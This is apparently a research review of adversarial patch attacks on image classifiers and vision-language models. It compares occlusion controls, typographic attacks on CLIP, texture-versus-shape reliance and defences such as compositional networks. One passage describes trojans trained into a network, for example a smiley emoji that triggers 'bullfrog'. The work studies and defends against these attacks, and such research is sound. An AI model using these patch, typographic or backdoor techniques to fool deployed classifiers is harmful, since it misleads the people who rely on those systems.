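For the natural patches that did succeed, the evidence is much weaker, because of how SNAFUE defines success:

$$\text{success rate} = \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{natural patch}) - \Pr(\text{target} \mid \text{no patch})$$

The rate is measured against the untouched photograph, so it includes the removal effect, or what a blank patch in the same place would have done. The patches were 100 by 100 pixels in 256 by 256 images, so they covered about 15% of each image. A square that large can easily hide an animal's head or the label on a bottle.

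Suppose the network assigns 5 of 50 photographs to the target class when they are untouched, 18 when they have a grey square added, and 30 when they have a picture of a cat added instead. SNAFUE would report a success rate of 50%, because the cat picture causes 25 more errors than the untouched photographs. The grey square alone causes 13 more, so the cat's content adds only 12, or 24 percentage points.

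The choice of classes matters here because the five classes most often confused with each source class are also the ones the network is most likely to predict when evidence for the source disappears. Covering a random part of one dog may leave a picture that fits a similar breed equally well. The occlusion explanation therefore also predicts the contrast between similar and distant classes, which might seem to show that natural features work best between related categories.

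Some results suggest that content matters for similar classes too. The selected patches did better when Casper and colleagues screened more candidates. All candidates hide equally large areas at random positions, so they would differ only by chance if their content had no effect. Chance can still produce some improvement, because a longer list contains more lucky candidates and the test reused the same photographs. Target crops also had a higher success rate than SNAFUE's pictures (10.4% against 6.9%), which suggests a content effect, though neither percentage is enough to tell how many patches would have succeeded without relevant content.

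A better control would repeat every test with the same source photographs and positions, but with three other kinds of patch:

- blank squares in several colours, to measure how often covering alone produces the target;
- natural images drawn at random from the pool, to measure the effect of pasting in any real picture;
- the best ten of 300 random natural images, to measure what screening achieves without the matching of embeddings.

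If the network labelled envelopes as cartons about as often with a grey square as with a cat, the cat would be irrelevant. If random photographs did as well as the cats, any unfamiliar object might be enough. But if cats did clearly better than all three controls, that would be good reason to believe the network associates cats with cartons. Recording the source and target logits would also show whether the cat raises the "carton" logit or only lowers the "envelope" logit.

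Even then, someone has to decide what the successful pictures have in common. Casper and colleagues found that pictures of cats make the network label envelopes as cartons, pictures of black and white birds make it label other things as killer whales, and pictures of red or orange cars make it answer "fiddler crab". They attribute the cat effect to a bias in the training photographs and the killer whale effect to the way the network represents images. Both explanations are plausible, but choosing pictures by matching their activations weakens the original argument for using natural images, because searching a quarter of a million pictures is itself a form of optimisation. The search could select photographs for some regularity in the pixels that people don't notice, and people could then wrongly attribute the effect to the cat.

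Casper and colleagues describe five ways in which SNAFUE can fail. The pool may not contain the relevant feature, or the search may miss it. Sometimes the selected pictures have nothing obvious in common, as with those that made the network label damselflies as dragonflies. Others resemble the target but get through the filter meant to exclude them, as African elephants did in the patches that made the network label a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant. Finally, the pictures may share several features, any of which could be responsible. Those that made the network label a redbone as a vizsla, both brown breeds of dog, contained brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and inspection alone couldn't show which of these mattered.

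### Testing the method on known associations

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by building the association into the network themselves, so that they know the right answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* with trojans, which are hidden associations that someone deliberately trains into a network. They altered a small share of the training images and labels so that, for example, a ResNet-50 learned to answer "bullfrog" when an image contained a smiley emoji. This trojan worked on 95.8% of test images. They blurred the edges of the pasted pictures during training to stop the network from learning to respond to a sharp border instead.

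Some triggers were objects already present in the photographs. The network learned to classify images containing a fork as cicadas, with a success rate of 30.8%. Nothing covers the rest of the scene in these images, so an ordinary object can change the network's answer through a learned association alone. This result is weak evidence of how often networks learn such strong associations from normal training.

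Casper and colleagues also used the trojans to test whether people can identify the cause from the pictures a method produces. They showed the results of each of nine methods to a separate group of 100 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. SNAFUE and two methods that generate synthetic patches were among the best, but people chose correctly no more than half the time with any method, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. A confident description of what a set of patches has in common is therefore weak evidence until someone tests it, even when content is certainly the cause.

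### Written words with a blank control

The control missing from SNAFUE exists for another kind of natural patch, a written word. Attacks that use written words, called "typographic attacks", work on vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. CLIP, an influential example, turns an image and a list of possible labels into embeddings and chooses the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. According to the history of these attacks in *QuISE* (2026), *Multimodal Neurons* (Goh et al., 2021) showed that a misleading label placed on an object can override the object in the model's classification.

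For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock next to the word "taxi". The dataset has 1,162 photographs, covering 660 kinds of object and 206 words. They also made a second version of each photograph by painting over the word in the note's colour, so the note still hides the same background but has no writing on it.

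Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. The table shows accuracy for some of these models, all from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Blank note | Note with a word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| CLIP, large transformer version (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP, a relative of CLIP (ViT-B-16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion parameters | 98.9% | 58.0% |
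| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Across the 99 models that work like CLIP, the word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Covering part of the image can't explain the drop, since both notes hide the same pixels and the blank one caused few errors at most. The writing must also have done more than confuse the models; it must have favoured the wrong answer specifically. With two options, a model that had lost all useful information would be right about half the time, and both CLIP models in the table fell well below that.

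The tendency also depends on training. When Westerhoff and colleagues compared models of one design trained on different collections of images and captions, accuracy on the notes with words ranged from 68% to 92%. This is expected if the models learn the connection between written words and labels from their data. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) provides evidence from inside the network, where changing the components of CLIP that respond most to text made the model more resistant without retraining.

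Tests with two answer options don't show what effect other kinds of writing would have. In *Language-biased image classification*, Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022) varied the relation between the word and the possible answers. They printed 150 words across the middle of 274 images and had CLIP classify the images into either broad categories, such as "animal", or specific ones, such as "dog". They counted how often adding a word changed CLIP's answer.

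| Word in the image | Broad categories as answers | Specific categories as answers |
|---|---|---|
| Broad category | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific category | 28.3% | 74.0% |

The two figures in each row come from the same images with the same words in the same place, so the words hide exactly as much in both cases. Only the list of possible answers is different. CLIP changed its answer far more often when the word itself was on the list. This difference is an effect of the words' content, and the comparison isolates it without needing a blank patch.

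The other two figures, 28% and 41%, are harder to interpret. Some answers changed to a category related to the word, which suggests that the word's meaning still mattered. Others may have changed because the letters hid part of the object or because any writing disturbs CLIP. Lemesle and colleagues used images without words as their baseline, so their results don't show how much each cause contributed.

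Lemesle and colleagues also found that the effect didn't depend on how similar the word's meaning was to the object's original label. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, report that choosing words by their similarity to the image raised success rates on CLIP by 21% over random choices. Lemesle and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the two words, while Wang and colleagues compared the text with the image. If a word's label already fits the image fairly well, the attack has to raise that label's score less to beat the correct one, so similarity to the image should help whatever the reason for CLIP's sensitivity to text.

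### Logos, misspellings and nonsense

Text can mislead a model without naming the target class. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) collected about 87,000 logos, symbols and pieces of text from a large set of web images. They removed text that spelled out the target class, then searched for items that moved a model's answer towards it. These included red and white designs and the string "J^P^N" for "Japan", and medical symbols and the misspelling "senors" for "senior".

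Qraitem and colleagues addressed the problem that SNAFUE left open. For every attack, they also masked the area under the pasted item and kept only the images that the model still classified correctly. Their success rate is the share of these images that the model assigns to the target class after the item is added. This is a targeted version of the conditional rate that Liang and colleagues used for person detection, and it has the same limitation. Covering part of the image may already have brought some of the remaining images close to an error. Several of the tasks had only two to four possible answers, such as "smiling" or "not smiling", so a small additional effect from the item could be enough to change the model's answer.

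Even with this stricter measure, some attacks succeeded about 90% of the time. Text worked best, followed by graphics that contained text and then graphics without any. Graphics without text matter most for the comparison with SNAFUE, because they show that purely visual items can work when covering alone doesn't change the answer. They often share an easily named feature with the target, such as the brown logos that led to "brown hair". But the search chose them because they worked, and Qraitem and colleagues didn't test whether the same logos in another colour would fail.

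None of these comparisons includes a meaningless string as a control. Psychologists have long used one in a similar experiment, in which people name a pictured object while ignoring a word printed over it. *An information-theoretic account of semantic interference in word production* (2020) describes four versions of the experiment. People name the object fastest when its own name is printed over it, slower with a neutral string such as "XXXXX", slower still with an unrelated word, and slowest with a related word.

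The same design would suit vision-language models, with a blank note as a fifth version. All five notes would cover the same pixels. Comparing the blank note with "XXXXX" would show the effect of writing regardless of its meaning. Comparing "XXXXX" with an unrelated word that isn't among the possible answers would show whether real words have a further effect, and comparing that word with the target's name would isolate the effect of naming the target.

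## How far image classifiers rely on texture, shape and colour

The content of most patches is harder to name than a written word, and accounts of network bias often explain it with the general claim that convolutional networks respond to texture more than to shape. If that is right, a small patch with the right texture might outweigh a whole object in plain view. The evidence for the claim comes from whole images rather than patches, and several later experiments cast doubt on it. Anilkumar Girija and Hoemann (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, still treat it as established and propose a network design to correct the bias.

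### The cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes or line drawings. Networks recognised these much less often than people did, but possibly only because the networks had never seen such pictures in training. The researchers therefore made pictures that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant.

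They made these pictures by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a network's responses match those for a photograph of an object and the Gram matrices of its responses match those for a photograph of a texture. Matching the responses preserves the object's layout. They used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, bottle and truck. All four networks in the test had classified every source photograph correctly. Five pictures for each pairing of categories made 1,280, but the analysis excluded 80 that had no conflict because their shape and texture came from the same category.

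Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. For the networks, Geirhos and colleagues mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the preference for shape is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

| | Answers that followed shape | Answers that followed texture |
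|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

VGG16, the network in the banana demonstration, had the strongest preference for texture.

The formula drops every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, gave the same pictures to a range of convolutional networks and allowed any of the 1,000 classes as an answer. The networks named the shape's class 4% of the time and the texture's class 21% of the time, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. The ratio also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

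### Three objections to the pictures

Burgert and colleagues' first objection is that the textures are not pure. Style transfer also carries over colours and small pieces of shape, so an answer that matches the "texture" may be based on one of those instead. Geirhos and colleagues' definition of texture allows it to include small pieces of shape, and their texture of packed bottles contains many bottle necks. Kim and colleagues found that how well networks recognised a class from its texture was partly correlated with how well they recognised it from outlines or edges alone, which would be odd if the textures contained no shape.

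The second objection is that style transfer applies the texture to the background as well as the object. Many classifiers average local evidence over all positions, so texture contributes everywhere, while shape contributes only where there are contours. Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which they cut textures to the outline of an object and left the background white. The networks' preference for texture was weaker on these images, though the researchers warn that they separate texture from shape less cleanly. Still, a filled outline lacks the object's inner contours, which by itself should have strengthened the preference for texture, so the result gives the objection some weight.

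Their third objection is that the icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, which may have nudged the human participants towards shape. Geirhos and colleagues asked another ten people to ignore shape and pick the texture, and these people still often picked the shape. But they clicked on the same icons, so the control doesn't remove the problem. Many of the textures were also hard to recognise, which may be a simpler explanation for the human result. Kim and colleagues measured how far people agreed on what they saw in the pictures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures.

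Only the first two objections matter for patches, because the networks never saw the icons.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a different measurement. They weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and recorded how much of its accuracy a network kept. They used three operations:

- Patch shuffling, which has nothing to do with adversarial patches, cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. A three-by-three grid breaks up the global shape but leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide. A six-by-six grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide and so breaks up local shape too.
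- Bilateral filtering replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours. Neighbours count for less the further away they are and the more their colour differs, so the filter smooths fine patterns but keeps strong edges fairly sharp.
- Greyscale conversion keeps the brightness of each pixel and discards its colour.

They applied these to 800 photographs from 16 categories and tested networks and twenty people. This time the people chose from a list of names instead of icons. The table shows the share of original accuracy that remained.

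| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, transformer version | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

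Losing local shape hurt the standard ResNet-50 far more than losing texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in texture bias. The two ResNet-50 rows describe the same architecture, so training can greatly reduce the dependence on local shape, although EfficientNet kept that dependence despite a modern training recipe.

The original claim holds up better than the title of their paper suggests. Geirhos and colleagues compared texture with *global* shape, and on that comparison the standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy when texture was suppressed. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since a pattern of bottle necks counts as texture under one and local shape under the other. Both sets of results fit a network that responds to patterns smaller than the object and depends less on how they fit together. The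 drop from 83% to 28% gives a rough size for these patterns, since most of what the network needed was preserved in pieces 75 pixels wide but lost in pieces half that width.

The 28% probably overstates the case. Shuffling creates hard edges between squares that don't belong together, and a network can react to those edges just as it reacts to a black square. Burgert and colleagues checked this by copying only the edges of the shuffled squares onto the intact photograph. With an eight-by-eight grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with shuffling. The edges accounted for nearly half the loss, though they also interrupt some real contours. The modern ResNet-50 scored about the same with the edges alone (0.55) but 0.34 with shuffling, so its advantage at that grid size doesn't come only from tolerating the edges.

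The scoring rule also matters a little. An answer counted as correct only if its category had a probability above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues instead took the most probable category as the answer, the 28% rose to 36%.

The photographs were also easy to classify, since they were mostly those a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and with 16 broad categories a network doesn't have to tell dog breeds apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept on average 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape still mattered more for 88% of the classes, but texture mattered more than the table's 80% suggests. The 1,000-class result is relevant here because most patch attacks target 1,000-class networks.

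Colour mattered least in nearly every test on everyday photographs. But converting medical images to greyscale greatly reduced performance on most of the datasets, and networks trained on aerial images depended heavily on texture and also on colour. A result about ImageNet networks may therefore not apply to the patches that Woo and Lee made for an aerial car detector.

### Were the suppressions equally strong?

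A network may lose more accuracy without local shape because it relies on local shape, or because shuffling does more damage than filtering. Burgert and colleagues' validation measurements suggest that the greater damage from shuffling is at least part of the reason. By their index, bilateral filtering left about 52% of the texture, while six-by-six shuffling left about 18% of the shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of its patterns at several scales, independent of any of the networks under test. They then computed how well the 16 categories separate:

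$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

$S_B$ measures the spread between the averages of the categories, and $S_W$ the spread within each category. The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) is 0 if an operation leaves the categories as distinct as before, and rises as they become less distinct. Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with an ordinary blur and shape with a distortion that bends the image like a rubber sheet. They applied each at many strengths and compared results at similar SDI values.

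All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under the blur than under the distortion, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. At one typical pair of settings, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy with the blur, 72% with the distortion and 88% in greyscale.

This is a fair criticism of the earlier comparison, but it doesn't reverse the result about local shape. In their shape test, Jiang and colleagues replaced shuffling with bending, which may leave many local parts, such as a beak, recognisable. Blurring removes some local shape along with the texture. By their measurements, it reduced the match between the original and altered contours to between 57% and 79%, depending on the measure. They also fitted the space in which their index measures separation to the same 800 clean images that serve as the reference. The clean categories may therefore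 look more distinct than they are, and part of the measured damage may only reflect a departure from those particular images.

Kim and colleagues tested shape and texture separately, without putting the cues in conflict or suppressing either one. They collected 6,000 images from 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape and ten mainly by texture, and prepared separate pictures of each cue. A network's sensitivity to a cue is the average of $1/r$, where $r$ is the rank it gives the correct class among all its classes, so a first place counts 1 and a second place counts one half. ResNet-50's texture preference, which is its texture score divided by the sum of its texture and shape scores, was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. That near-even balance depends on the categories, though. The texture categories include strawberries and brain coral, the shape categories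 include clocks and hourglasses, and a harder set of clocks would have moved the figure towards texture.

Whether classifiers rely more on texture or on local shape therefore remains unsettled. The experiments consistently show only that colour usually contributes least to recognising everyday objects and that the balance between the other cues changes a good deal with training.

### Preferring a cue and relying on it

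A network can prefer one cue when two conflict and still not need it to classify correctly. Suppose a cat's texture contributes 6 points to the right class and its shape contributes 5, while the strongest competing class in the photograph scores 4. When texture and shape indicate different classes, the network follows texture every time, 6 to 5. But if someone removes the texture from an ordinary photograph, "cat" still scores highest, 5 to 4, so the network loses no accuracy.

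The reverse is possible too. If shape contributes 5 points and texture 3, the network follows shape when the two conflict, but it needs both cues in any photograph where a rival class has 6. So the results of Geirhos and colleagues and those of Burgert and colleagues can both be correct, because the two groups asked different questions.

A network's reliance on a cue bears mostly on the removal effect, because suppressing a cue takes evidence away, as covering part of an object does. If a network depends on local shape, even a blank patch should make it less accurate when it covers the part the network relies on. Preference between cues bears more directly on the content effect, because a cue-conflict picture adds evidence for a wrong class while evidence for the right one remains, as an adversarial patch beside a banana does.

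Even so, a texture preference of 78% doesn't mean that patches work through texture. A cue-conflict picture shows one class without its texture and another without most of its shape. In a patched photograph, the banana keeps its shape, texture and colour, and the patch may use any cue or several at once. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the whole image, while a patch may cover only a few percent of it. And an optimiser can drive a network's features well beyond the values a natural texture would produce.

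It is at least as plausible that patches work through local shape. A patch 50 pixels wide can hold much of the structure that the standard ResNet-50 seemed to need, such as an eye or the slots of a toaster. If patches do work this way, that would also help explain why Yang and colleagues found that networks trained to depend more on shape resisted their textured patches no better.

Low reliance on colour does not rule out that a patch works through its colour either. None of these three tests put the colour of one class in conflict with the shape of another. A network might recognise a maypole in a photograph almost as well without colour, and still classify another image as "maypole" because it has a bright enough border.

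### Suppressing a cue inside the patch

It would be more direct to suppress cues in the patch itself and leave the rest of the photograph alone. Replacing the whole content with black or noise, as in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, removes every cue at once and so can't tell them apart. Let $x_p$ and $x_r$ again be the images with the adversarial and the blank patch, and $x_{p-c}$ the image with the adversarial patch after an experimenter has suppressed cue $c$ inside it. The share of the content effect that remains is

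$$R_c = \frac{m(x_{p-c}) - m(x_r)}{m(x_p) - m(x_r)}$$

where $m$ is the margin. In the invented banana example, the margin was −1 with the blank patch and +5 with the adversarial one, a content effect of 6. If the margin is +4 with a greyscale version of the patch, $R_{\text{colour}}$ is 5/6, or 83%, and colour contributes little. If it is +1 after the patch's squares have changed places, only 2/6 of the effect remains, and the arrangement matters a great deal. The network answers "toaster" in all three cases, so a success rate would miss the difference.

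The operations need adjusting for use inside a patch. Squares 37 pixels wide would barely divide a 50-pixel patch, so the experimenter should shuffle at several smaller sizes. Filters must stop at the patch's border, or they will mix in pixels from the table. Running the same operations on photographs of real toasters would also help. If a blur hardly affects how the network classifies those photographs but stops the patch from working, the patch does not depend on the cue the network normally uses to identify a toaster.

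Optimised patterns can be fragile, so the test also needs to be limited to patches that survive a small shift, such as those optimised over many positions and rotations. The single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues failed after a shift of one pixel. Any of the operations above would probably break them, and an experimenter could wrongly attribute the failure to whichever cue was tested first.

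No study seems to have run this test in full, with all three cues and a blank patch for reference. The closest is *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), in which Shao tried to make patches less conspicuous. Shao optimised universal, targeted patches of 70 by 70 pixels on one ResNet-50 and tested them on another, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Some patches could use only part of the brightness range. Shao then altered the finished patches in two ways, by adding the same constant to every colour value and by blurring over three-by-three pixels.

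| Change to the finished patch | Full brightness range | Range of 0.35 | Range of 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 89.5% | 74.2% |
| Constant added | 90.8% | 87.9% | 75.3% |
| Blurred | 47.8% | 22.7% | 10.1% |

Shao concludes that a patch needs no specific colour and that local texture is the key feature. The claim about colour goes too far, because the experiment shows only that overall brightness matters little. Adding the same constant to red, green and blue makes a patch lighter or darker but preserves the differences between the three, so a red circle on a green background is still red on green. Shao also chose the constant so that no value left the permitted range, which leaves almost no room for a shift in a patch that already uses the full range. A greyscale version would have been a better test of colour.

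The blur had a large effect, but besides removing texture, it softens the edges of small shapes and erases pixel-level patterns that mean nothing to people. The loss of those patterns may explain the effect, because the blur was very slight. When Jiang and colleagues blurred whole photographs over 11 by 11 pixels, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy. Shao's full-range patch kept only 53% of its success after a blur over 3 by 3 pixels. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the patch depended on finer detail than the network needs to recognise ordinary objects.

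*Patch Shortcuts* tested the role of colour only in part. Its pixel-shuffling control showed that colour alone was not enough for the patches to work, but they might still have needed colour in combination with a pattern. Only a greyscale version could show whether they did.

Shao's brightness limits are also an example of a different kind of experiment, which restricts the patch during optimisation. A new patch limited to about a third of the brightness range did as well as an unrestricted one. This shows that an attacker doesn't need the rest of the range, but the original patch may still have used it. Likewise, a successful patch optimised in greyscale would show that an attack doesn't need colour, but not whether the toaster sticker's colours contributed to its effect.

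## Changing the network instead of the patch

Another test keeps the attack and alters the network. If patches work because networks depend on texture, a network that depends less on texture should resist them. If patches work by hiding parts of the object, a network that copes with missing parts should resist them. But the alteration may fail to remove the intended weakness, or it may change something else as well. Attackers also usually make new patches for the altered network, so a successful attack shows only that some patch still works, and that patch may use a different cue.

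### Training on stylised images

To reduce the preference for texture they had found, Geirhos and colleagues applied style transfer to all of ImageNet, giving each photograph a randomly chosen texture but keeping its label and shapes. A picture labelled "cat" still has the outline of a cat, but its texture no longer helps predict the label, so a network trained on these images has to learn from shape.

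Yang and colleagues tested their textured patches on such a network, which they considered the best available defence, and found that it did not help. Squares that each covered 4% of the image cut its accuracy from 73.7% to 0.5%, and targeted attacks succeeded about as often as on an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Size of each textured square | Stylised training: reached target | Area covered | Ordinary ResNet-50: reached target | Area covered |
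|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.3% | 8.36% | 97.6% | 7.80% |
| 4% | 100% | 10.31% | 99.7% | 9.97% |
| 10% | 100% | 15.52% | 100% | 15.36% |

This result could mean that texture bias isn't what makes the patches work, or that the training didn't remove the bias. Yang and colleagues' network classified 73.7% of ordinary photographs correctly, which gives the second explanation some support. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, trained DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, on stylised images alone, and it classified only 52.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. The comparison is loose because the two networks have different designs, but it suggests that Yang and colleagues' network had also learned from ordinary photographs, where texture is still useful. A network that follows shape when shape and texture conflict may also still respond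 to a strong texture.

Even on the first reading, the result counts against texture only in the narrow sense, not against learned associations in general. Nothing in stylised training should make a network ignore the small parts of objects in the dictionary textures. A simple test would be to show the network the dictionary images by themselves. If it still recognised the class, the training would have left the relevant association in place.

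Naseer and colleagues ran a test that is harder to dismiss, because the training had clearly changed the network's preference. Their DeiT-S followed shape in 93% of its decisions on cue-conflict pictures. When they attacked transformers and a ResNet-50 with untargeted universal patches, the versions trained on stylised images were more vulnerable than the ordinary ones.

For the transformers, this may reflect general fragility. The stylised versions were trained without the usual data augmentation (random changes to the training images), and they also performed much worse on images with noise and blur. General fragility is a less likely explanation for the ResNet-50, because neither of its versions had this augmentation and both performed about equally well on such images. So a preference for texture over shape is probably not the main reason universal patches work.

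### A plain patch that covers half a percent

Yang and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-152 built to resist faint adversarial changes spread over the whole image. Its training images included such changes, and extra layers smoothed out noise in its features. It kept 45.5% accuracy after 100 steps of a standard attack of this kind. But plain rectangles of optimised colour reduced its accuracy from 61.6% to 0% while covering only 0.48% of the image on average.

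In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 240 pixels, or three squares each nine pixels wide. An ordinary ResNet-50 required 5.41%, about eleven times as much. The smaller figure is an average that includes photographs the network already misclassified, which may have needed almost no patch. Even if those needed none, the average for the rest would be below 0.8%.

Covering so little of the picture seems unlikely to remove enough evidence to cause an error. More than 99% of the picture is still visible, usually including nearly all of the object. The search can choose the most important spot, but it could do the same on the ordinary networks, where it needed far more area. If covering were the whole explanation, the hardened network would have to depend on tiny details in almost every photograph. Small margins could be part of the reason, since a network with 61.6% accuracy may be close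 to an error on many of the images it classifies correctly, but Yang and colleagues don't report the margins.

A more plausible explanation is that the rectangles' colours and sharp edges act as signals. The network had been trained on small changes to many pixels, which did not teach it to limit its response to the large changes a rectangle makes to a few. The targeted attacks fit this explanation. One-colour patches reached the chosen class on 38.3% of images, compared with at most 27.7% on the four ordinary networks, and they covered less area. If they only hid evidence, they should not have become better at producing a class chosen in advance. Textured squares of 2% did somewhat worse than on the ordinary networks, at 84.0%.

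An experimenter who used a plain rectangle as a blank control on this network could therefore mistake the effect of the rectangle's content for the effect of hiding the object. Repainting the rectangles in several other colours, without moving them, would test whether the colour matters.

### Networks built to ignore covered parts

The best evidence for a link between patches and occlusion comes from the compositional networks that Cosgrove and colleagues tested. These networks keep the layers of VGG16 up to its fourth pooling step, then replace the rest with a probability model for each class. The model describes which local features $f_i$ to expect at each position $i$ if the class is present. An outlier model, learned from images without the objects, describes everything else. Leaving aside the several variants of each class, the score for class $y$ is

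$$s_y = \sum_i \max\big[\log p(f_i \mid y),\; \log p(f_i \mid \text{outlier})\big]$$

If a patch hides a car's wheel, the features there fit the car model badly, and that one position could greatly lower the car's score. The outlier model limits the drop because the position's contribution can't fall below the outlier value.

Cosgrove and colleagues used two attacks that need only a network's output probabilities: PatchAttack, which uses textured patches, and the patch version of Sparse-RS, which searches at random for a position and pixel values for each image. Patches could cover up to 10% of the image. The table gives success rates on PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs of objects such as cars.

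| Network | Untargeted, four textured patches | Untargeted, Sparse-RS | Targeted, four textured patches | Targeted, Sparse-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 95.4% | 99.6% | 88.0% | 84.7% |
| VGG16 trained on adversarial patches | 79.5% | 75.4% | 53.3% | 33.5% |
| Compositional network | 24.9% | 18.0% | 8.2% | 5.8% |

The compositional network had never trained on adversarial patches, yet it resisted them much better than the VGG16 that had. All three networks were at least 96% accurate on unpatched images, so the compositional network's resistance didn't come with poor accuracy on ordinary images. But a single textured patch that could cover half the image still succeeded against it 71.8% of the time.

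This is what the occlusion explanation predicts, but the design also limits how much any one region can contribute. The network scales each $f_i$ to length 1 and compares it with stored directions $\mu_k$, also of length 1, through terms of the form

$$p(f_i \mid k) = \frac{e^{\sigma_k \mu_k \cdot f_i}}{Z(\sigma_k)}$$

where $\sigma_k$ sets how sharply the probability peaks around $\mu_k$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up correctly. The product $\mu_k \cdot f_i$ can't exceed 1, so $\log p(f_i \mid y)$ has a ceiling, $M$. Each position's contribution to any class lies between the outlier value and $M$, and its contribution to the margin can't exceed the difference between them. The classifiers described earlier that average their local features have no such ceiling, so a patch can drive its local scores very high. In the compositional network, the lower limit protects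 against hidden evidence and the upper one against strong misleading evidence.

The network also uses features with narrower receptive fields, about 100 pixels wide after VGG16's fourth pooling step compared with 196 after its last convolutional layer. Narrowing them was enough to stop the corner attack that Saha and colleagues tested on an object detector.

The compositional network also stopped most of PatchAttack's targeted attacks, which depend heavily on content. In one example, the attack pasted in pieces that looked like wheels, and the network treated them as occluders. This suggests that a mechanism built for covered objects can also block misleading content. Cosgrove and colleagues could have separated the two effects by switching off only the outlier model, or by comparing grey and textured patches in the same places, but they report neither test.

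Some of the failures on traffic signs look like real occlusion. The compositional network located the patch correctly but still confused the sign with a similar one, because the patch covered the part that distinguished them. Even without a patch, its accuracy on these signs was only 61.7%. Fine-tuning it and combining it with an ordinary network raised that to 93.0%, but also raised the success rate of a single textured patch from 23.7% to 64.4%.

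Both attacks worked without access to the network's weights. An attacker with the weights could search directly for patches that fit a wrong class's model better than the outlier model, and the network might be less robust to those patches.

### Training with pieces of other pictures

Training can also teach an existing network to cope with covered objects. In Patch Mixing, Lee and colleagues replaced random squares of each training photograph with squares from another photograph and mixed the labels in proportion. If 20% of a dog picture came from a cat picture, the label became 80% dog and 20% cat. After this training, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, ignored inserted squares about as well as a comparable transformer.

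On three sets of pictures with hidden objects, the training improved ConvNeXt's accuracy by 0 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the network's size and the test. For the transformer, the change ranged from −2.3 to +3.9 points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the method helps convolutional networks but not transformers, which is true on average but not in every test. They did not try optimised adversarial patches.

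In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) tested a similar method, CutMix, against PatchAttack's textured patches. CutMix pastes one rectangle from another photograph into each training image and mixes the labels by area. ResNet-50 with standard training was 19.7% accurate under attack. Training with CutMix raised this to 49.1%, about the same as DeiT-S, at 47.7%. Adding random changes such as colour shifts and distortions raised it to 52.4%.

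This is a large gain from training that contained no adversarial patches. But CutMix trains the network both to recognise a dog when something covers part of it and to weight a small piece of a cat only in proportion to its area. The second directly counteracts the effect of a small patch with strong content.

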